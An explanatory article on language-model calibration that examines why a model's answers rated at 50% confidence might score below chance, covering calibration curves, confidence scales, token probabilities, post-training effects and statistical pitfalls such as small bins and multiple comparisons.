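# Why language models can score below chance on questions they rate as coin flips

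## What does it mean to score below chance on a coin-flip question?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some tests ask a model for both an answer and its confidence, which is a number for how likely the answer is to be right. Psychologists were asking people for the same two things decades earlier. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study of how well people judge their own knowledge, included the question "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" Suppose a model answers "the Panama Canal" with 50% confidence. The answer is wrong, since the Suez Canal is more than twice as long, but the confidence may still be reasonable. Giving 50% on a two-choice question means treating the answer as a coin flip, and about half of such answers should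 be wrong.

A model's result on one question can't show that it scores below chance, but its results on a thousand questions might. If a model rates a thousand of its answers as coin flips and gets only 400 right, the low score needs explaining, because flipping a coin would get about 500 right.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments on people, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) call a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that are true matches the probability the judge gave them. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model rates at 70% are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the same condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and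 Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from knowledge. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. By the same logic, a model that knows nothing, guesses at random between two options and always states 50% confidence is calibrated.

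### Reading a calibration curve

Lichtenstein et al. check calibration in four steps. They collect many answers with their confidences, sort them into bins of similar confidence, calculate the share of right answers in each bin, and plot that share against the bin's mean confidence. Here are the first three steps for an imaginary model and 100 two-choice questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
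|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 5 points |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10 points |
| All (mean 74%) | 100 | 66 | 66% | 8 points |

The plot shows each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. All six points here fall below the diagonal.

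Overconfidence for the whole test is mean confidence minus the proportion correct, so 74 − 66 = 8 points. Work on language models more often reports the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. ECE is also 8 points here, because every gap has the same sign. But it would still be 8 if the coin-flip bin were right 60% of the time instead of 40%, so that bin has to be checked separately to see whether its accuracy is below chance.

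The edges of the bin also matter. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven models, sorts answers by confidence into ten equal intervals and adds a bin for answers at exactly 100%. It has no separate bin for exactly 50%, so coin flips share an interval with answers at 55%. If the mean confidence in that interval is 54%, a calibrated model is right 54% of the time. An accuracy of 51% would be mild overconfidence but still above chance.

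### Overconfidence is not the same as scoring below chance

In the table, answers in the 90% confidence bin are right 85% of the time. The model is overconfident in this bin, meaning its accuracy is below its stated confidence, but it may still know a good deal.

The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two options, so an answerer that knows nothing will score 50% on average. To score reliably lower, its choices have to line up with the wrong answers, whether through bad information or through a guessing habit that happens to run against the answer key. This can affect a whole test. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 got 35% of 10,000 yes/no questions right, at a mean confidence of 94%. It can also happen on the answers a model is most confident in. *Do Large Language Models Know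 What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a model that was right on 33.7% of the forecasts in its 90–100% confidence bin. Both results involve high confidence, so neither concerns questions the models rated as coin flips.

The imaginary model in the table shows a narrower pattern, with below-chance accuracy only in the lowest-confidence bin. It gets two thirds of the questions right overall, and its accuracy rises with every step in confidence, so its confidence helps show which answers to trust. The below-chance accuracy is easy to miss in an overall score because the coin-flip bin contributes only 2 of the 8 points of overconfidence.

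### Four options, or none

On a question with k options, the chance level is 1/k, or 25% for the usual four. If a model gives 50% confidence on a batch of four-option questions and gets 35% right, it is overconfident by 15 points but still beats random guessing by 10. This can happen when the model eliminates two options and guesses randomly between the other two. If the right answer is among the remaining two 70% of the time, the model picks it in half of those cases and scores 35%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-option questions, distinguishes the two kinds of guess in its prompt, which defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among all four options.

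When a question has more options, a model can be more overconfident while still scoring above chance. On the ten-option questions in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), where random guessing is right 10% of the time, Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time, and mean stated confidence across the models was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy.

Open-ended questions, such as "What is absinthe?" in Lichtenstein's review, have no meaningful chance level because a blind guess is almost never right. A model that gives 50% on such questions and gets 30% right is overconfident, but "below chance" does not apply. Confidence and correctness are also harder to define when many different wordings or answers would be acceptable, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense discuss.

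### Two scales, and what happens at exactly 50%

The half-range method is one of two standard ways to ask for confidence on a two-choice question. Answerers first pick the option they think is more likely, then give the probability that their pick is right, from 50% to 100%. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989), Yates, Zhu and colleagues used a form with six values to circle, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

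With the full-range method, the researcher names one option in advance, say the Suez Canal, and the answerer gives the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 100%. The answerer doesn't pick an option, so the researcher infers the choice from the probability. An answer above 50% counts as choosing the Suez Canal. If the answer is below 50%, the researcher subtracts it from 100% and counts it as choosing the Panama Canal, so 20% for Suez becomes 80% for Panama.

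An answer of exactly 50% favors neither canal, so its score depends on the scoring rule. Lichtenstein and colleagues count half of these responses as right, assuming that a person who had to choose would choose at random. Michael and colleagues ask models for a probability on every option, treat the highest as the choice and split the credit when options tie. Both rules fix the accuracy of exact ties at 50%, so ties can't contribute to a below-chance result. Under a different rule, they can. Suppose a tie goes to the option listed first, and that option is correct in only 40 of 100 tied questions. The coin-flip bin then shows 40% accuracy, which reflects the order of the options, not the model's knowledge. The half-range method avoids this problem because the answerer has to pick an option, and picks can be wrong more often than right.

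The evidence is less clear on whether the scale changes how well calibrated people look. Earlier studies had conflicting results. *Confidence and Accuracy* (Nemestothy, 2024) reported an experiment with 232 people, who scored better with the half-range method. *Range of confidence scale and consumer knowledge calibration* (Pillai, 2014) compared a 25–100% scale with a 0–100% scale on multiple-choice questions, with 434 students, and found no difference.

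Some tests of language models mix the two methods: the model picks an answer and then rates it from 0 to 100. The rating it gives a guess can depend on how the prompt describes the bottom of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models that the lowest number meant "no confidence", so a model guessing between two options could sensibly write 0, where a probability scale would call for 50. They also tried scales with a higher floor and rescaled every range to 0–1 before scoring, so that an 80 on a 60–100 scale became 0.5. A bin at 0.5 on a rescaled range may therefore contain no answers that the model considered coin flips.

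### Why nobody can coherently report 40%

The answer key shows that 40% of the answers in the table's coin-flip bin are right, so it might seem that the model should have stated 40% confidence in them.

Someone trying to answer a two-choice question correctly can't coherently be 40% confident in their answer. Exactly one option is right, so the two probabilities add up to 100%, and 40% for the Panama Canal means 60% for the Suez Canal. A person who believed that would answer "the Suez Canal" with 60% confidence. The same reasoning applies to any confidence below 50%, so the lowest coherent confidence in a chosen answer is 50%, which is why the half-range scale starts there.

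No permitted confidence number would therefore have made the coin-flip bin calibrated. If the model could learn that its picks in this bin are right only 40% of the time, it could improve its score by reversing them. It would then get 12 out of 20 right in the bin and 70 out of 100 on the test, and the proper confidence for the reversed answers would be 60%. But only someone outside the model can detect a below-chance bin, and only after a group of answers has been marked.

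The argument holds only if the answerer picks the option it rates as more likely. Sun and colleagues told their models to do this even when unsure, but people do not always do it. In the same study, 588 people each answered ten yes/no questions and rated their answers from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded from their main analysis 43 people who had rated at least half of their answers below 50%. These people may have been incoherent, or they may have taken the scale to measure how much they knew about the subject. A language model usually writes its answer before its confidence, and that order does not force the number to fit the choice, so it can answer "The Panama Canal" and then give 40%.

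With four options, the same report can be coherent. A person who gives 40% to the chosen answer and 20% to each of the others has no reason to switch. The lowest coherent confidence in the chosen answer is 25%, when all four options seem equally likely.

### Stated confidence and token probability

The confidence discussed so far is stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes when a researcher asks for it. Researchers can also measure confidence without asking. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, researchers can use the probability of that letter, called its token probability, as a measure of confidence.

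Some of the probability usually goes to tokens that are not answers, so Michael and colleagues rescale the options' probabilities to sum to 1. If the letter A has 0.45, B has 0.35 and everything else shares 0.20, dividing by 0.80 gives about 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. If the model then answers with the likelier letter on a two-choice question, that letter's rescaled probability must be at least 50%, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Stated confidence is guaranteed to be at least 50% only if the answerer is coherent.

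Stated confidence and token probability can put the same answer in different bins. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. The two measures also use different prompts, which can change the answer itself. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), models chose the same option under both prompts on only 73% of the African-language questions from one test, so each kind of confidence has to be scored against the answer it came with.

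Token probability also depends on the text in front of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five models fixed and changed only that text. The mean token score of those answers, most of them short phrases, was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Written reasoning causes a related problem. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the high probability it then gives the letter C largely reflects that sentence and does not reflect any doubt the model showed earlier.

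### Candidate explanations

A below-chance score on the questions a model rates as coin flips has at least six possible explanations. The sample may be small, and a fair coin lands heads 8 times or fewer in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Response error, the random variation in turning an inner degree of confidence into a reported number, may put answers in the wrong confidence bins. The questions may be misleading, so that the clue most answerers rely on points to the wrong option. The test's builders may have kept questions because models got them wrong. When unsure, the model may default to a guess, such as "yes", that is wrong more often than right on that test. Or the model's confidence may itself be miscalibrated, in which case the gap would remain on questions drawn at random from a defined population.

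## What do models' least confident answers look like?

The six explanations all assume that a model rates some of its answers at about 50%, but many models hardly ever do. When they state confidence as a number, they often rate even their least confident answers at 80% or 85%, so a poor score on those answers doesn't show how models perform on questions they rate as coin flips.

### Five models and 10,000 yes/no questions

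The fullest comparison of models with people on two-choice questions comes from Sun and colleagues. To get questions whose answers the models could not simply remember, they used a rule-based method originally designed to catch models stating false facts. The method derives new facts from those in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. For example, Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, so the claim that he won it is false. Other rules reverse a relation or chain two facts together. GPT-4o then worded each derived fact as a question beginning "Is it true that". The 10,000 questions are split equally among ten subjects, from geography to religion.

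Three of the five models were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1) and two were small models from Meta (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). All five date from 2024 or earlier. Each had to reason step by step, choose yes or no, and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each model's results to show how accuracy changed with stated confidence.

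| Answerer | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Slope | Fitted accuracy at 100% confidence | Confidence at which fitted accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 1.36 | 43% | none |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 2.57 | 80% | 88% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 2.77 | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 1.46 | 83% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 0.67 | 65% | 78% |
| People | 66% | 70% | 0.52 | 81% | 40% |

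The last column follows from the two before it. The slope is how many points accuracy changes when confidence changes by one point, and a calibrated answerer has a slope of 1. When stated confidence is 10 points lower, accuracy is about 25 points lower for GPT-4o and o1, and about 15 points lower for Llama 3.1. These models are therefore more overconfident on answers they are less sure of. Llama 3.2 is the exception, with a slope below 1.

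The people in the table answered questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand for ambiguity. A bonus scheme made reporting an honest probability their best strategy. They were about as accurate as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but much less confident. They gave nearly 35% of their answers a confidence of 50%, which was the bottom of the scale and their most common choice. Of those answers, 54% were right, slightly above chance.

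On the same 2,000 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 68% and o1's to 81%, so ambiguous wording may account for some of their errors on the full set. GPT-3.5 stayed at 35%, which it also scored in each of six runs through the full set, and that consistency rules out bad luck. A tendency to favor "yes" or "no" could produce such a score, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the correct answers are "yes".

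### Where accuracy would fall below one half

The fitted line gives a model's expected accuracy at any stated confidence. For GPT-4o,

expected accuracy = 0.80 − 2.57 × (1 − confidence).

This gives an accuracy of 54% at 90% confidence and 29% at 80% confidence. The same calculation for o1 gives 58% and 31%. If the lines hold, both models would do much worse than a coin flip on answers they rate at 80%, while Llama 3.1 would still be right 54% of the time at that rating.

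Sun and colleagues plot accuracy at each level of confidence but do not tabulate how many answers each level contains. A second experiment in the same paper provides a partial check. Its 1,161 participants answered questions, and about two thirds of them then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own. The models' confidence was 90% or lower in about 35% of cases, and they were right in 51% of those. When their confidence was above 90%, they were right 78% of the time. The sizes of two regression samples imply that the models' confidence was 80% or lower in only about 5% of cases.

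This low-confidence group has an average measured accuracy of 51%. Accuracy could still be below one half at confidences of 80% or 85%, as the lines for GPT-4o and o1 predict, but the paper's tables do not separate those bins or the three models. People's revisions are consistent with the low average. Seeing a model answer with a confidence between 80% and 90% did not make people more accurate, while seeing one above 90% raised their accuracy by about 10 points.

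None of this evidence covers the coin-flip bin itself. The line for GPT-4o can't hold down to 50% confidence, because it would give an accuracy below zero there. The bin must also be very small. Each model's mean confidence and standard deviation, a measure of spread, limit the share of answers at 50% or lower. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the share of values at least d below the mean is at most s² / (s² + d²), where s is the standard deviation. GPT-4o has a mean of 94% and a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so d is 44 and the ceiling is 1.4%, or about 140 of its 10,000 answers. The ceiling is 0.9% for o1 and 7.4% for Llama 3.1, which has the widest spread. The true shares may be much smaller.

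### A Dunning-Kruger effect or a squeezed scale?

Sun and colleagues interpret the steep slopes as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate their performance by more than skilled people do. They argue that a model's answer and its confidence both come from its training data, and that the model cannot detect what the data left out. A person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realize that they know little Roman history, but on this account a model picks the answer that best fits its training, with nothing to indicate that other Roman figures exist.

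The experiment measured the slopes but did not test this mechanism, and a simpler explanation is possible. In a regression with one predictor,

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of correctness ÷ standard deviation of confidence).

GPT-4o's confidence correlates with correctness about as strongly as people's does (0.27 against about 0.22). But its confidence varies much less, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points against 20 for people. Calculating the slope involves dividing by this standard deviation, so GPT-4o's slope is steeper. If its confidence varied as much as people's and the correlation stayed the same, its slope would be about 0.6, close to the human value of 0.52.

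In the paper, the models stated their confidence in the facts they had used and in their reasoning, as well as in the answer. The researchers multiplied the first two numbers to get another measure of confidence, which had a standard deviation of 8.3 points for GPT-4o. Using this measure with the same answers lowered the slope from 2.57 to 1.54 for GPT-4o and from 2.77 to 1.64 for o1.

On this second reading, GPT-4o expresses most of its range of certainty with numbers near the top of the scale, so an 80% from GPT-4o means roughly the same as a 50% from a person. This is still bad calibration, since anyone who takes the 80% literally will be misled. But while the Dunning-Kruger reading implies that models lack the information needed to tell when their answers are unreliable, this reading implies that they have some of that information and that the stated number conveys it poorly.

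Models and people also tended to be unsure about different questions. The correlation between their confidence levels was only 0.08, so we can learn little about the questions models are least sure of from those in people's coin-flip bin.

### Why the 50% bin is nearly empty

Models other than these five also state high confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models asked for a number usually gave one between 80% and 100%. The numbers also tend to be multiples of five, so a model may use only 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 for nearly all of its answers. With GPT-4o's slope, the step from 85 to 90 corresponds to a 13-point difference in accuracy.

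Two studies from 2026 measured the pile-up of answers at high confidence in small open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models released in 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, although they were right 59% to 76% of the time. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers.

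Wang and colleagues found the same thing in newer models that write out their reasoning. They sampled ten responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to each question in a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 50%, and confidence was concentrated at the top of the scale for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Neither study used two-choice questions, so neither measured a coin-flip bin. But their results suggest that such a bin would probably hold few answers. If a model states 50% confidence on 2% of its answers, a 1,000-question test yields only 20 answers in the bin, too few to rule out bad luck as the cause of a below-chance score.

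Larger models can also report a narrow range of confidence. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. GPT-4o was right 95% of the time on high school biology, with an expected calibration error of 3 points, and 35% of the time on expert chemistry, with an error of 49 points.

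A model's calibration can depend on how researchers ask for its confidence. Xu and colleagues also showed GPT-4o ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. With this method, its calibration error on expert chemistry fell to 16 points. The researchers suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it. But the method gives one estimate for all ten questions, so it cannot identify which answers are coin flips.

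When Cacioli replaced the percentage scale with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the ratings mostly stopped piling up at the top. But five of the seven models answered correctly less than 5% of the time under this prompt. Mid-scale ratings are of no use if the prompt that produces them also prevents the model from answering the question.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random. Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565 when they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 on a general knowledge test. The same models passed a screening test on other tasks, in which they could keep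 or withdraw an answer and bet on it, so their low AUROC scores with the 0–100 scale do not show that they cannot express doubt at all.

### Token probabilities use more of the scale

A model's token probabilities can show uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Llama 3.2 3B answered 23% of ten-option questions correctly. Its expected calibration error was 62 points for stated confidence and under 9 points for token probabilities. This error is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model's mean token probability was at most about 31%. The model was spreading its probability over several options while stating high confidence in its answer.

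But for Gemma 3 4B, token probability and stated confidence were both badly overconfident on the same questions, with calibration errors of 50 and 78 points respectively. The comparison can also vary with language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, which used open models such as Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability on a knowledge test in African languages but not on its English version.

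In Cacioli's test of seven small models, the token probability of an answer typically explained about 6% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. The answers with token probabilities near 50% may therefore include few of those that the model rates at 50% in words, so a below-chance result for one kind of confidence does not establish the same result for the other.

A later paper, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), compared how well several signals from Gemma 3 4B separated its right answers from its wrong ones on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to random. A measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity after the answer reached 0.805. The model's internal state contained much more information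 about its errors than its stated confidence did. This counts against the general claim that models have no internal sign of weak knowledge. It does not refute Sun and colleagues' Dunning-Kruger explanation, because they tested different models on different questions.

### What post-training does to stated confidence

Language models first learn to predict text, and post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and give useful answers. Their stated confidence depends heavily on post-training. Cacioli's first study included the version of Llama 3 8B that had not been post-trained. In trial runs, that model continued the text instead of giving a confidence number, so the study could not compare its stated confidence with that of the post-trained version.

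Post-training also changes token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that training on instructions raised token probabilities in many languages with little or no gain in accuracy. It also cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that in models trained on human ratings of their answers, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities. So neither measure is a neutral record of what the model learned from text.

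Post-training can reward calibration directly, but the pile-up at the top makes this difficult. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward was

R = Z − (C − Z)²,

with C for stated confidence and Z for correctness, as before. The second term is a penalty that is smallest, on average, when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

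Suppose the model's answer to a question is right half the time. If it states 50%, the average penalty is 0.25. If it states 95%, the average penalty is 0.45, so 50% is the better number. But the model learns only from numbers it tries. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for a number equals the probability of writing it times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the model writes 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 50% in the remaining one, the signal for 50% is about 0.002. If it wrote the two numbers equally often, the signal would be about 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

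Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell during training, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model shifted between a few numbers it used often, without starting to use the rest of the scale. Its mean confidence differed by only about 10 points between two sets of math problems on which its accuracy differed by 39 points.

To widen the range, Wang and colleagues added a training step before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question the model solves half the time, a right response gets a target of 75% and a wrong one gets 25%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses at each target value, and it used more of the scale afterward.

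This recipe gives every wrong response a target below 50% and every right response a target above 50%. Targets close to 50% go to rare mistakes on easy questions and rare successes on hard ones, while a question that the model solves half the time produces no target of 50%. The targets for each question still average out to its success rate, so the training does not push confidence up or down overall. Even so, an answer at 50% need not come from a question on which the model is split between two options.

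Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B had a more extreme outcome. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set each question's target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The first version of the training kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the share of answers with near-maximum confidence grew slightly. When Cacioli put the other questions back, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of 1,000 test answers, it gave 5% to 494, of which 22% were right, and 95% to 498, of which 77% were right.

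Cacioli got this result by making a change after the planned experiment had failed, and it has not yet been replicated. The middle of the confidence range may be empty because few training questions had a target near 50%. On 85% of them, the model got either all ten answers right or none. A model that once stated 95% on everything can learn to separate good answers from bad ones without stating confidence near 50%.

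### Does "50%" mean one half or "I don't know"?

When a 50% does appear, it may not be a probability estimate. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people sometimes answer "50" to express that they have no idea, as in the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", rather than to give a 50% chance.

Using 50 to express ignorance cannot by itself push a two-choice bin below one half, because even random guesses are right half the time. If some people write 50 because they can't put a number on their doubt, the bin will also contain answers that rest on some knowledge, and its accuracy will be above one half. Suppose that nine in ten answers in the bin are pure guesses and the tenth comes from knowledge that is right 90% of the time. The bin is then right 54% of the time, the figure that Sun and colleagues found for people. Other mixtures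 would give the same result, so the match doesn't prove that people in that experiment used 50 in this way.

Using 50 to mean "I don't know" matters much more when there are four options. A model that writes 50 and then guesses among all four will be right 25% of the time and appear overconfident by 25 points. Varying the number of options can therefore show whether a model means 50 as a probability or as "I don't know". On questions it knows nothing about, a model that treats the number as a probability should write 50 with two options and 25 with four, while a model that uses 50 for "I don't know" would write it in both cases.

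The closest existing test on models appears to be *ConfidenceBench*, which includes 50 questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It tested fifteen models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 generations. On these questions, the models tended to write 25%, the correct confidence for a random guess among four options. But the prompt had given them that number, so the result shows that they could follow a definition, not what they would write for "I don't know" without one.

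The models were also right on these questions far more often than one time in four. A model can guess the color of a kiosk from what kiosks usually look like, and that may be enough to beat chance. The least confident answers here were right more often than the models' stated confidence implied, which is the reverse of a below-chance result. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was spread over the whole range, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and almost never around 50%.

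### Low-confidence answers from newer models

The lowest accuracy at about 50% confidence comes from one of the newest models tested. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked it to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to solve them. After the researchers removed problems that already had solutions or had no clear statement, 87 remained. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

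The model had put its confidence between 50% and 59% on 42 of the 87 problems, and it solved two of those, or 4.8%. That is far below its stated confidence, but solving a problem meant producing a full proof or a counterexample, and such an open-ended task has no chance level. If the researchers had asked only whether each conjecture was true or false, random guessing would have been right half the time.

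The meaning of 50% is also uncertain here because it was the lowest probability that qualified a problem for the list. A rating of 50% or 55% may have meant little more than that the problem was good enough to include. And because the model chose the problems itself, it may have tended to pick ones whose difficulty it underestimated. Its ratings were still somewhat informative, since it solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, and about 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher rating than one it didn't.

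Models' least confident football forecasts still did much better than chance. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven model versions predict whether matches would end in a home win, a draw or an away win, and rate their overall confidence. Because models use the confidence scale differently, the analysis ranked each model's forecasts from least to most confident instead of comparing the ratings directly. Ranking also avoids empty bins, since every model has a least confident group whatever numbers it writes. The outcome the models thought most likely came true in 49.8% of the least confident group and 73.1% of the most confident, while random guessing among three outcomes would be right a third of the time.

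## Can random error alone push the coin-flip bin below one half?

Coin-flip bins are often small, so the first thing to check when one scores below chance is sampling error, which is luck in which questions the test contains and which guesses turn out right. Sampling error can move a bin's accuracy in either direction. Response error is randomness in the confidence the model reports, and it raises the coin-flip bin's accuracy if the model's inner confidence is well calibrated.

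### How badly guessing can score

Suppose a model guesses on every question in its coin-flip bin, so that each answer has a 50% chance of being right. With 20 answers, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of right and wrong. Of these, 60,460 contain six or fewer right answers, so the chance of a score that low is 5.8%. The same binomial calculation works for a bin of any size.

| Answers in the bin | Right | Accuracy | Chance of a score this low from guessing |
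|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 18 | 36% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 72 | 36% | about 1 in 20,000 |

An accuracy of 36% is weak evidence against guessing in a bin of 50 and very strong evidence in a bin of 200.

Researchers often attach error bars to an accuracy p by using a normal approximation, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works poorly for small n. If a model gets 2 out of 10 questions right, the formula gives a 95% interval from −5% to 45%. That range includes negative accuracies, which are impossible, and excludes 50%, even though a model that guesses would get 2 or fewer right more than 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 6% to 51% and so includes 50%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained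 the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

When a bin is small, a test can also miss accuracy that is truly below one half. With 20 answers, a score counts as below chance at the usual 5% level only if five or fewer are right. A model whose true accuracy in the bin is 40% would score that low about 13% of the time. Detecting this shortfall 80% of the time takes about 160 answers. If the model rates 2% of its answers at 50%, collecting that many takes about 8,000 questions.

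### Picking out the lowest bin

The probabilities in the table apply to a single bin chosen in advance. A researcher who tests eleven models, as Michael and colleagues did, and then looks for the lowest coin-flip bin has eleven chances to find a dip. If each model guesses on a separate set of 20 questions, the chance that at least one gets six or fewer right is 48%. If the researcher also tries five prompts per model, there are 55 bins, and the chance rises to 96% if the bins are independent. Trying different bin edges or splitting the questions by subject adds more chances.

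A fair correction counts every bin the researcher looked at, including any left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two such corrections. Holm's procedure sorts the results by p-value, here the chance that guessing would produce a score at least that low. With eleven bins, the smallest p-value has to be below 5%/11, or about 0.45%, the next below 5%/10, and so on until one fails. The lowest-scoring bin of 20 questions would therefore count as below chance only with three or fewer right answers. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

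Choosing whole tests by their scores has the same effect. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) simulates a perfectly calibrated guesser who predicts tosses of coins that land heads between 50% and 100% of the time. She knows each coin's chance of landing heads and states it as her confidence. Over all the tests, her confidence and accuracy both average 75%. But on the tests where only 60% of her predictions come true, her mean confidence is still about 73%.

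The effect on her 50% predictions follows from Bayes' theorem. Right predictions outnumber wrong ones by 3:1 over all tests, but by only 1.5:1 on the tests with a 60% score. On those tests, the odds that each of her coin-flip predictions is right are therefore halved from 1:1 to 1:2, so only a third of them are right. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the dip comes entirely from picking out unlucky tests after seeing the scores.

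### Why reworded questions add little evidence

A test can have far fewer independent questions than prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) expands 315 questions into 1,575 prompts by adding four variants of each, for instance by renaming things or reordering clauses. A model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong for the same reason, so five wrong answers may reflect a single chance error.

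Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same question. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Suppose the 200 answers in a coin-flip bin come from 40 questions in five versions each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 200 answers are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 40, and the probability of scoring 36% or lower by guessing is about 4%, compared with 1 in 20,000 in the table.

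The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in a score, for several well-known tests. On a test of 250 math questions that each appear in ten languages, grouping each question's translations together almost doubled the standard error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled it.

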